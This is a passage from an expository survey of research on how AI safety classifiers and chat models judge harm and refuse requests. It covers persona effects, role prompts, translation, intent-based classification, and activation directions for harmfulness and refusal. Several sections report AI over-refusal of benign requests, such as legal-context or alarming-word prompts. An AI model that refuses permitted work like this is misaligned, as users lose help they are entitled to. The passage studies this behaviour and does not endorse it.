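When two classifiers disagree about a request, their developers have usually made too many different choices for anyone to tell which one caused the disagreement. Experiments that change one thing at a time can narrow down the cause. Some researchers give the same language model the same items and change only the role it plays. Others keep the user's aim the same and change the language, the vocabulary or the stated purpose. If a new role changes the labels, the reason may be different values, although the role may also bring different beliefs. If rewording a harmless request changes its label, at least one of the labels is usually a plain mistake.

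### Political personas and hate speech

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave political personas to six open models and had them label hateful content. The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 machine-written descriptions of people. Each model first took the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, in the role of each persona. The test scores answers on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers then picked the 400 personas with extreme positions, 100 from each corner of the compass. For a separate comparison, they picked 200 from the far left of the economic scale and 200 from the far right.

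Three text-only models labelled 10,000 statements from the hate-speech dataset Hate-Identity. The other three models, which also process images, labelled 458 memes. All of a model's personas judged the same items, so differences between their labels can't come from the items.

Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the models, labelled 78.0% of the statements correctly without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. However, the kinds of errors differed between personas from different corners.

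| Personas given to Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-authoritarian | 78.9% | 73.8% | 51.1% | 31.5% |
| Left-authoritarian | 78.1% | 79.2% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| Right-libertarian | 78.2% | 80.9% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Left-libertarian | 77.9% | 83.5% | 49.5% | 36.7% |

For every 1,000 statements, the left-libertarian personas caught about 21 more hateful ones than the right-authoritarian personas did, but wrongly flagged about 31 more that were not hateful. Because these differences nearly cancel out, the left-libertarian personas' accuracy was only one percentage point lower.

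Left-libertarian personas flagged the most items in five of the six models, usually by a few percentage points. The exception was a small image model that caught fewer than one hateful meme in ten with personas from any corner, so its ordering isn't very informative.

### How much of the change is caution

Civelli and colleagues don't give false positive rates, sensitivities or criteria, but we can calculate them from the averages they published. Precision times the share flagged is the share of all statements that are both flagged and hateful. Dividing this by recall gives the share that are hateful:

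$$\pi = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share flagged}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.511 \times 0.315}{0.738} \approx 0.22$$

The full dataset is 30% hateful, but the figures for every corner and all three text models imply that about 22% of the sample is hateful, so they are at least consistent with one another. The false positive rate is then the share of statements wrongly flagged divided by the share that are not hateful. The remaining figures come from the formulas of signal detection theory.

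| Model | Personas | Recall | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-authoritarian | 68.7% | 17.9% | 1.41 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left-libertarian | 72.0% | 20.0% | 1.42 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Right-authoritarian | 74.2% | 16.6% | 1.62 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Left-libertarian | 79.6% | 19.4% | 1.69 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right-authoritarian | 73.8% | 19.7% | 1.49 | +0.11 |
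| Llama-3.1-70B | Left-libertarian | 83.5% | 23.7% | 1.69 | −0.13 |

In the small Llama and in Qwen, sensitivity barely depends on the persona, but the criterion is lower for left-libertarian personas. We would expect this pattern if the personas differed only in caution.

The large Llama's sensitivity changes too. Its left-libertarian personas had a recall of 83.5% at a false positive rate of 23.7%. If they had only been less reluctant to say "hateful", recall at that false positive rate would have been about 78%, so more than half of the rise in recall came from closer agreement with the reference labels. Reduced reluctance could explain the whole rise only if the bell curve for hateful statements were about 40% as wide as the curve for the others, which seems unlikely.

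These numbers are not enough to attribute the change in criterion to values or the change in sensitivity to understanding. Suppose the large Llama's personas minimise expected loss and know that 22% of the statements are hateful. The right-authoritarian personas then treat a miss as 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and the left-libertarian ones treat it as 4.5 times as bad. But the left-libertarian personas' criterion would also fit a ratio of 3.1 if they believed that 29% of the statements were hateful. They would then have the same values as the right-authoritarian personas but expect more of the statements to be hateful.

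The higher sensitivity could come from values, because the people who labelled the dataset may have had a left-libertarian idea of hate speech. A right-authoritarian persona that understands every statement but doesn't count some of the attacks as hateful would have a lower sensitivity on this test.

### Attacks on the left and on the right

The personas from the far economic left and right labelled 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. The dataset labels all of them hateful, so the share flagged equals recall. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

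| Group attacked | Flagged by left personas | Flagged by right personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |

Personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own side than opposing personas did. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. In the small Llama, the left personas flagged more posts regardless of the target. Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models are more partisan, but they note that comparing Llama with Qwen can't settle this because the two differ in more than size.

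These results are better evidence than those on ordinary hate speech that a persona changes more than the model's caution. A persona that only lowered the threshold for flagging would flag more attacks on both sides, as the small Llama's left personas did. In the larger models, the persona must also affect how the model judges attacks on particular groups. The model may give more weight to harm done to the persona's own side, or it may judge insults against Republicans to be fair comment more often than insults against liberals. We can't tell which from these posts. The test also included no harmless posts, so we can't tell whether a right-wing persona that flags abuse of Republicans would also flag ordinary criticism of them.

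Personas with similar politics agreed with one another more, and the gap was much larger on political posts than on ordinary hate speech. On the political posts, the large Llama's average kappa was 0.58 for two personas from the same corner of the political compass and 0.41 for two from different corners. On ordinary hate speech, the figures were 0.88 and 0.84.

### Why a persona may not resemble the people it describes

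Human raters who were more liberal gave prompts lower harm scores in the survey by Li and colleagues, whereas left-wing personas usually flagged more hate speech. This may be because the human raters judged requests for information or help, while the personas judged statements that may attack a group. Many liberals are probably relaxed about giving out information but strict about insults.

Another reason is that a persona shows how a model imitates a kind of person, and the imitation may be poor. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the ratings of real groups with those of language models told to answer as members of those groups. For offensiveness, the personas that raised a model's ratings most also moved them furthest from the real group's, with a correlation of −0.93. For politeness, the personas improved the match, but mainly because most of them raised ratings that had been too low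 to begin with, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. In both cases, the persona moved all the ratings together, in a direction that did not reliably depend on the group.

Civelli and colleagues compare personas with one another, which removes any shift that all personas share. But they chose the personas by their results on the Political Compass Test, so the groups may also differ in other details that could cause a shift, such as occupation or education. The test is also a crude, Western measure of politics, as they acknowledge. Their results are good evidence that a short description can change a model's standard for "hateful", but weak evidence about the standards of actual conservatives or libertarians.

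### Roles that change refusals

Companies often give chat models a role in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, tested how such roles affect refusals in three small open models. The study used twelve short descriptions, which Cao calls traits: four professions (such as a librarian), four personality traits (such as being empathetic), and four characters with little respect for rules (such as an edgy hacker). Each model was given harmful and benign requests with each trait and without any trait.

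In one benign example, a researcher asks how to get access to classified documents about national security. A helpful answer would mention public archives and freedom of information requests. Llama-3.2-3B answered when it had no trait but refused with nine of the twelve traits. It refused as a librarian "helping a patron find reliable sources", and even as an AI with no restrictions that answers anything, but it answered as a hacker. It's hard to see whose values would produce that pattern. Part of the explanation may be that Cao counted deflections as refusals. For example, a paediatrician who replied that government archives were outside her field would count as refusing.

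The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ from the model's decision on the same request without a trait. The table shows this rate for benign requests before and after training that Cao developed to make decisions more stable. It also shows the share of benign requests that each model refused without a trait.

| Model | Refused without a trait, before | Refused without a trait, after | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
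|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25.4% | 24.1% | 20.3% | 7.7% |

In all three models, roughly a fifth of the flips went against the trait's overall effect on refusals. In Llama, for example, traits flipped 11.4% of decisions but changed the overall refusal rate by only 6.9 percentage points on average, so about 9.1% of decisions changed in the main direction and 2.3% in the opposite one. A change in caution can't explain the opposite flips, because a trait that only made a model more cautious would only turn answers into refusals. Some of them may be chance, since a model that samples its words at random can answer a request on one run and refuse it on the next.

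To stabilise the decisions, Cao first measured how each trait changed a model's activations on harmful requests, and found that four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation between traits. The training then penalised the model when its activations along those directions differed from what they would have been without the trait. The training used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, so the model could not meet the training objective by refusing everything. The flip rate also fell for three traits that Cao had kept out of the training, such as being a museum guide.

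The training makes a model's decisions consistent across roles, but doesn't make them correct. After training, Gemma still refused about 24% of benign requests when it had no assigned trait, and two of the three models refused slightly more than before. Cao calls a decision objective if it depends on the content of the request and not on the assigned role, but a model without a trait also applies a standard that somebody trained into it. The method keeps that standard fixed when the role changes, even if a company might have good reasons to vary it. For example, a company could reasonably want a poison-control service and a homework app to answer the same question about bleach differently.

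### Training on different people's preferences

Training changes the model itself, while a persona changes only the prompt, so training experiments should show more directly how the values of the people who supply the labels or ratings end up in a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes chat models trained on feedback from different groups of people. Models trained on women's feedback wrote less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on feedback from White and Black raters differed in a similar way. The effects were small, between 0.035 and 0.049 on the scores used, but statistically significant.

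The effects were also narrow. Training on women's ratings of toxicity did not measurably change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not measurably change toxicity. If the same is true of safety classifiers, a developer who has liberals label hate speech need not expect the classifier to label drug requests as liberals would. But the experiment measured how models write, and a model can write more politely without changing what it classifies as harmful.

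*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to change the values without recruiting different groups. The method scores candidate responses on a list of separate qualities, including helpfulness and harmfulness, changes the weight of one quality, and trains the model on the responses that then score highest. This design is attractive because the weight is an explicit number that someone chose. An experimenter could double the weight on avoiding harm and then check whether the model's false positive rate and recall move along a single curve.

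Comparing existing models is easier but much less conclusive. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, had four older models label posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In an earlier test, Llama 2 had refused most often of the four to complete stereotypes about social groups, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four models labeled most of the Weibo posts neutral, while experts considered most of them pro-Russian. The models that had refused more often in the earlier test also chose "neutral" slightly more often.

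Safety training could have taught the models to avoid taking sides, but the rankings could also match by chance, since two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. Rogers and Zhang also stress that the models differed much less in labelling than in refusals. The posts contained Chinese puns and coded insults, such as calling the Russian army a "veggie goose", and a model that misses the insult will treat the post as neutral however it was trained to handle controversy.

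### The same request in another language

Translation ought to be a good test of whether a classifier understands requests, because it changes every word and keeps the meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial chat models. They analysed the responses with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. In their version, the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

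$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr)$$

The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty is $\beta_i$, the language's difficulty is $\gamma_L$, and any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language is $\tau_{iL}$. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is larger for prompts that sharply separate safer models from less safe ones.

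The last difficulty term is the most relevant here because it can reveal prompts whose meaning or cultural weight changes in translation. Translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation, though a few bad translations caused extreme values. Native speakers found that some well-translated prompts depended on ideas specific to a culture. For 22 of the 61 configurations, most of them versions of Grok, English was the language with the most unsafe responses.

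Every prompt in the main dataset was harmful, so the analysis can't separate how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (sensitivity) from how readily it refuses in general (criterion). Zhang and colleagues find that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others, and conclude that a shared mechanism is responsible, but general caution would produce the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how the same models treat harmless requests in each language.

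*TukaBench* (2026) includes a set of benign prompts in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of them, probably because they reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the sentence. Languages differed more clearly in how often the answers were incoherent or off the subject, which was more common in the African languages. These answers are failures to understand, so researchers who count them as refusals will make a model appear more cautious in Igbo than in English. A model will also appear more helpful than it is if every response that isn't a refusal counts as an answer.

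False refusal rates can differ a lot even between widely spoken languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless task, rewriting hateful sentences to remove the hate. The models refused much more often in Spanish than in the other languages tested. The refused sentences were about as long as the rest, so length does not seem to be the reason. The paper suggests slang and idioms as the explanation, which is plausible, but the sentences could also differ in many other ways.

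The way researchers detect refusals can also introduce a difference between languages. OR-Bench's keyword detector recognises only English refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) extended the benchmark's approach to French and German. It took its keywords from refusals that models had written in those languages, because translated English phrases might not match what a model writes in French.

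### Authority, keywords and paraphrases

In the same work, small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt gave a legal setting, even though a court or a prosecutor has good reasons to ask about crime. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* cites a study with a similar result, in which models refused cybersecurity requests more often when the prompt said that the user had authorisation.

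This has at least two possible explanations. The models may have learned that people who claim authority are often trying to get round a safeguard, so the claim raises their estimate that the user means harm. Or the models may treat mistakes as more serious in a legal setting, since bad advice in a criminal case can put someone in prison. The refusals would look the same either way, but asking the models how likely the user is to mean harm would help tell the explanations apart.

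Even instructions about the form of the answer can change how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge how offensive a text was, sometimes in the role of a persona. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when the prompt let it respond freely, and most models refused less when the prompt insisted on a label. These results come from older models. The text and the possible consequences were the same under each prompt, so neither the danger nor the seriousness of an error can explain the difference. The wording of the instructions made little difference when the models instead had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, so the subject of the task seems to matter too.

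Guard models have a similar weakness when they check responses. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that they can give different safety scores to two responses with the same meaning, so at a fixed threshold one might pass and the other fail. The paper proposes having a language model paraphrase a response several times, discarding paraphrases that change the meaning, and training the guard model to score the remaining versions consistently. The method is inexpensive because it needs no human labels.

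That training can reduce the influence of wording without anyone deciding what is harmful, but the scores can be consistent and still wrong. A guard model that rates all advice about medicines as dangerous can meet the training objective by giving every version of a sentence about aspirin the same high score. Someone also has to decide which paraphrases have the same meaning. A blunt sentence may insult the reader while a polite one with the same information does not, and a classifier applying a harassment policy should detect that difference.

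### Stating the intent before the label

A more ambitious way to reduce the influence of wording is to have the classifier state what the user wants before labelling the request. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 prompts, for this purpose in *Paved with True Intents*. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset for the guard model WildGuard, and kept those that their own classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Human annotators then wrote one sentence about the user's intent for each prompt and labelled it on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

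After the researchers reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. The annotators' labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels for only 72% of the prompts. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the labels in the rest of WildGuardMix are probably more reliable. Unlike a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, one trained on AIMS has to state an intent. It also learns from people who applied a different standard from WildGuardMix's to about a quarter of the difficult prompts.

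For this reason, comparisons between classifiers trained on the same AIMS labels are the most informative. Ferrao and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to produce those with the highest reward. Both versions had to reason about the user's intent, state it and give a label. One was rewarded for giving the right label in the right format. For the other, the reward also depended on how close the stated intent was to the one given by a human, as judged by another language model.

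| F1 score | Reward for the label | Reward for label and intent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test set | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The average score rose by less than two points, but the gains were much larger on XSTest and ToxicChat, where alarming words in harmless prompts cause many of the errors. If both versions caught all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, the scores imply that the number of safe prompts flagged fell from about 42 to about 18 out of 250. Scores fell on two of the other datasets. The reward for intent probably helped most with prompts where the user's aim is obvious despite the alarming words.

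Another experiment by Ferrao and colleagues is less convincing. They trained models to prefer the human-written intents to wrong ones that a model had produced. The average F1 score was 0.792 without this training and 0.812 for the trained version they selected for the main comparison. But they had repeated the training with ten different sets of wrong intents, and the average across those runs was only 0.795. A variant that concentrated on wrong intents with the right label averaged 0.786, slightly worse than no extra training.

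Their analysis of individual errors is the most useful result for separating how a model reads a request from how it weighs the harm. On ToxicChat, many errors of the simplest intent-trained model were harmless prompts that it flagged because of alarming words. The version rewarded for intent labelled 71 of these correctly. In six of the 71, the two models described the user's intent in largely the same words but chose opposite labels. The simpler model had apparently identified the user's intent correctly and flagged the prompt anyway. A benchmark would count these six errors the same as misreadings, although better reading would not have prevented them.

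The simpler model's label may have reflected the risk of misuse, or a keyword may have triggered it regardless of the intent the model had just written. Six cases are too few to tell. An experimenter could supply the intent and vary only the wording of the prompt. If the label changed, keywords would be the likely cause, but if it stayed "harmful" for every wording, the model's standard would be the better explanation.

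Ferrao and colleagues already use part of this design when they produce wrong intents. They have a model guess several intents for a prompt, then label the prompt with each intent held fixed. When the label changes with the intent, the disagreement is about what the user wants. The same method could show whether two classifiers disagree about anything besides intent. If they received the same intent and still gave different labels, their standards or thresholds would have to differ, unless they ignored the intent.

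A single sentence about intent, however, gives only the most likely intent and leaves out how likely the others are and how much damage they could do. Most people who ask about growing a dangerous virus are probably students or scientists, so a classifier that relies on that sentence might label the question benign, even though a rare attacker could use the answer to start an epidemic.

About 30% of the simpler model's errors remained after all of the more elaborate training methods. These included errors on harmless prompts with alarming words and on dual-use requests. Better reading comprehension might still fix the first kind, but it probably can't fix the second, because two people can agree that a user wants to know how a piece of malware spreads and is probably a student, yet disagree about whether to answer.

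## Harm judgments inside the models

The intent a classifier states doesn't always determine the label it assigns, so researchers have also looked for a judgment of harm in a chat model's activations before the model writes anything.

### Turning labelled requests into a direction

The usual method needs two sets of example requests, one harmful and one harmless. Researchers run each request through the model, record the activations at one token and one layer (a stage of the model's processing), average them over each set, and subtract:

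$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

$H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $h(x)$ the activations for request $x$. The result, $v$, is a list of thousands of numbers that defines a direction in the space of activations. The further a new request's activations lie along $v$, the more they resemble those for the harmful examples. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also add $v$ to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. If the output changes, that is better evidence that the model uses whatever $v$ captures than a correlation would be.

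In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this method at the end of the prompt and concluded that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), adding this direction made chat models refuse harmless requests. But models usually refuse plainly harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction learned from such examples could track harm, refusal or both.

Later work also questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of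 them had nearly the same effect: refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

In signal detection terms, steering seems to have changed the models' criterion, meaning how readily they refuse. However, Joad and colleagues chose their test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. That choice set the model's sensitivity on the test to zero, so the test can't show how steering affects a model's normal ability to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

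### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish harm from refusal in three open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes the markers that the chat format adds to show that the user has finished. At both points the model has access to the entire request.

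At each token, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. These averages are the centres of two clusters. They then looked at requests for which harm and refusal come apart, namely harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way "to sever my employment with a company", presumably because of the word "sever". For a request with activations $h$, the score

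$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

is positive if $h$ is closer to the first centre, $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$, and negative if it is closer to the second.

Zhao and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of requests grouped by harm at the last token of the user's text. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the centre of the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the centre of the harmless group. At the neighbouring tokens they tested, the representations did not group by harm for both kinds of request in all three models. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused the request, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

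A model's activations at the end of a question about severing employment resemble those for harmless requests, even when the model refuses to answer. This suggests that the refusal does not usually result from misclassifying the question as one about violence.

Subtracting the centres gives a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between these directions is only about 0.1. Either direction can cause refusals when researchers add it to harmless requests. At the best layer, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of these requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

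Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, using a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No", even though the word sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2 start answering "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Llama 3 behaved similarly. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect whether the model judges a request harmful, while the refusal direction seems to affect how inclined it is to use the words of a refusal.

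The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the two directions to different parts of the prompt. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when restricted in the same way. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise responded to the original request instead of the question. They describe their work as an existence proof and tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

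The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the direction for hate, harassment and violence and the directions for other categories averaged 0.6, while the average for the corresponding refusal directions was 0.89. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that 55 directions for narrower kinds of harm share one dominant component. The two findings are compatible because directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are still quite similar.

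### The comparison with Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the end of the user's text and labels the request harmful if the result is positive. The detector needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They took requests that each chat model had handled wrongly and compared Latent Guard's labels with those of Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on far more data. The table shows the share of these requests that each detector labelled correctly.

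| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmful but answered: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but answered: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84.4% | 100.0% | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 50.0% | 91.6% | 59.4% | 54.6% |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons, but it did badly on data unlike its examples. The next table gives its results on ToxicChat, with sensitivities calculated from the two rates.

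| Detector | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 31.7% | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% | 0.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 0.2 |

The Llama 2 version caught the most unsafe messages, but only because it flagged most messages, whether safe or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off at zero and acknowledge that this may not be the best value. A better cut-off would not help much because the sensitivities are so low.

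On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version initially caught 21.5% of the sexual content. After the researchers added a small number of sexual examples, such as 50, to the harmful set, it caught 94.1%. They changed only the examples that counted as harmful, not the chat model. These figures cover only harmful items, so we can't tell how many harmless ones the new version would flag.

### Newer models

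*HARC* (2026) finds harmfulness and refusal directions with a similar structure in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extends the result to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model's harmfulness direction had a sensitivity of 5.0 on the test prompts and a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction. But the cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the end of the user's text, because their defining prompt sets overlapped. A low cosine between two directions can therefore depend on where researchers measure them and which prompts they use.

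The evidence from steering is weaker in newer models. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the question-answering test, steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. It changed none of Llama's answers in a stricter version of the test, which matched the steering strength and added a random direction for comparison.

In the same work, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on a model's moral judgments more broadly. He used three datasets of moral stories, fables and ethical examples to find directions that separate moral from neutral text, then swapped that part of the activations between matched requests with different moral verdicts. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the moral verdict, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone reproduced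 33% of the effect on refusal.

If this is right, OLMo can judge a request immoral in ways that hardly affect whether it refuses. But the OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and its statistical tests don't rule out chance as the cause of the gap. There was no such gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on the verdict and 85% of the effect on refusal. So even if harm and refusal are separate in most chat models, what leads to a refusal may differ between models.

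Over-refusal may also work differently from other refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French. The model's activations grouped mainly by task, with refused prompts close to answered ones for the same task. The average direction from answered to refused prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests, and it varied by task.

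This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests were close to refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. Both findings could be right, because the refused requests in Zhao's test were short questions from XSTest. In a mixture of translation, decryption and other tasks, the differences between tasks may be much larger than any difference due to refusal.

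### Predicting refusals from named features

A direction summarises a judgment in one number, which doesn't show what the judgment is based on. Researchers can get more detail from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models then name each feature after the texts that activate it.

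Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used such features to predict refusals by Llama-3.2-3B. Out of 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between prompts labelled harmful and prompts labelled harmless. They then fitted a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{75} w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted log-probability that the model will reply "I can't". If $\hat{y}$ is above a threshold, the formula predicts a refusal. The weights would be useful if they showed how much each kind of harm counts in the model's judgment.

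However, on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicts refusals only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. It was correct for 69.6% of held-out prompts, compared with 68.0% for guessing. The improvement over guessing was somewhat larger on a set of harmful prompts, half of which the model refused. The formula was correct for 63.9% of those, compared with 50% for guessing.

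The weights are also hard to interpret. When Habibi and colleagues analysed harmful prompts alone, the largest weight towards refusal belonged to a feature for general requests for information, although the model refuses less often when that feature is active. They think this weight offsets the others in the formula. A feature for generalisations about religious and ethnic groups had a large weight towards answering. Of the 50 prompts that activated it most, the model refused 32.0%, compared with 42.9% overall. This weight matches the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model's activations mark stereotypes as harmless, or as harmful without leading to a refusal. Habibi and colleagues also warn that the weights may reflect biases in the labels used to choose the features.

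### Whose labels define the direction

All of these methods start from labelled examples. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical mix of 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The resulting direction reflects the dataset makers' view of what is harmful, along with any other differences between the two sets of prompts.

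Some of those other differences are trivial. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests had learned trigger words and typical ways of phrasing instructions, and that simple methods based on short sequences of words performed about as well. Maskey and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish refusals of harmful prompts from over-refusals almost perfectly as early as the first layer, before the model had done much processing. They suspect the probe was using differences in wording between the datasets. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a model's internal harm reading also shifts with how plainly a request is worded.

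Models may refuse a request because of a topic's legal status or reputation rather than its physical danger. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested small models with questions about illegal substances that aren't biologically toxic, including how to grow psilocybin mushrooms. Some models refused these more often than questions about hazardous biology. A direction learned from such refusals would partly track legality, even if researchers labeled it "danger".

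*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that information about safety "already lives in LLM hidden states". Its probes on Llama-3.1-8B have F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. These scores are good evidence that the model's activations contain enough information to predict each dataset's labels. But the same activations may also predict the labels of people who disagree with a dataset's annotators, so a high score can't show that either group's judgment is the model's own.

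An invented example shows how a direction can hide such a disagreement. Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first rises with physical danger and the second with political content. Clearly harmful requests have activations of (4, 0), and clearly harmless requests have activations of (0, 0). Disputed requests, such as those for leaflets calling for a strike, have activations of (2, 3). One group of raters labels all the disputed requests harmful, and the other labels them all harmless.

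| Clearly harmful | Clearly harmless | Disputed | Cosine between the groups' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | −0.20 |

With mostly clear cases, the two directions are almost identical, but the two detectors still label every strike leaflet differently if each group puts its cut-off halfway between its own two averages. A researcher who compared only the directions might wrongly conclude that the raters' values don't matter. Studies that use blatant requests and everyday instructions also rely on clear cases, as in the first row, so agreement between their directions is little evidence of agreement on borderline requests.

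### Why reading and refusing don't divide into fact and value

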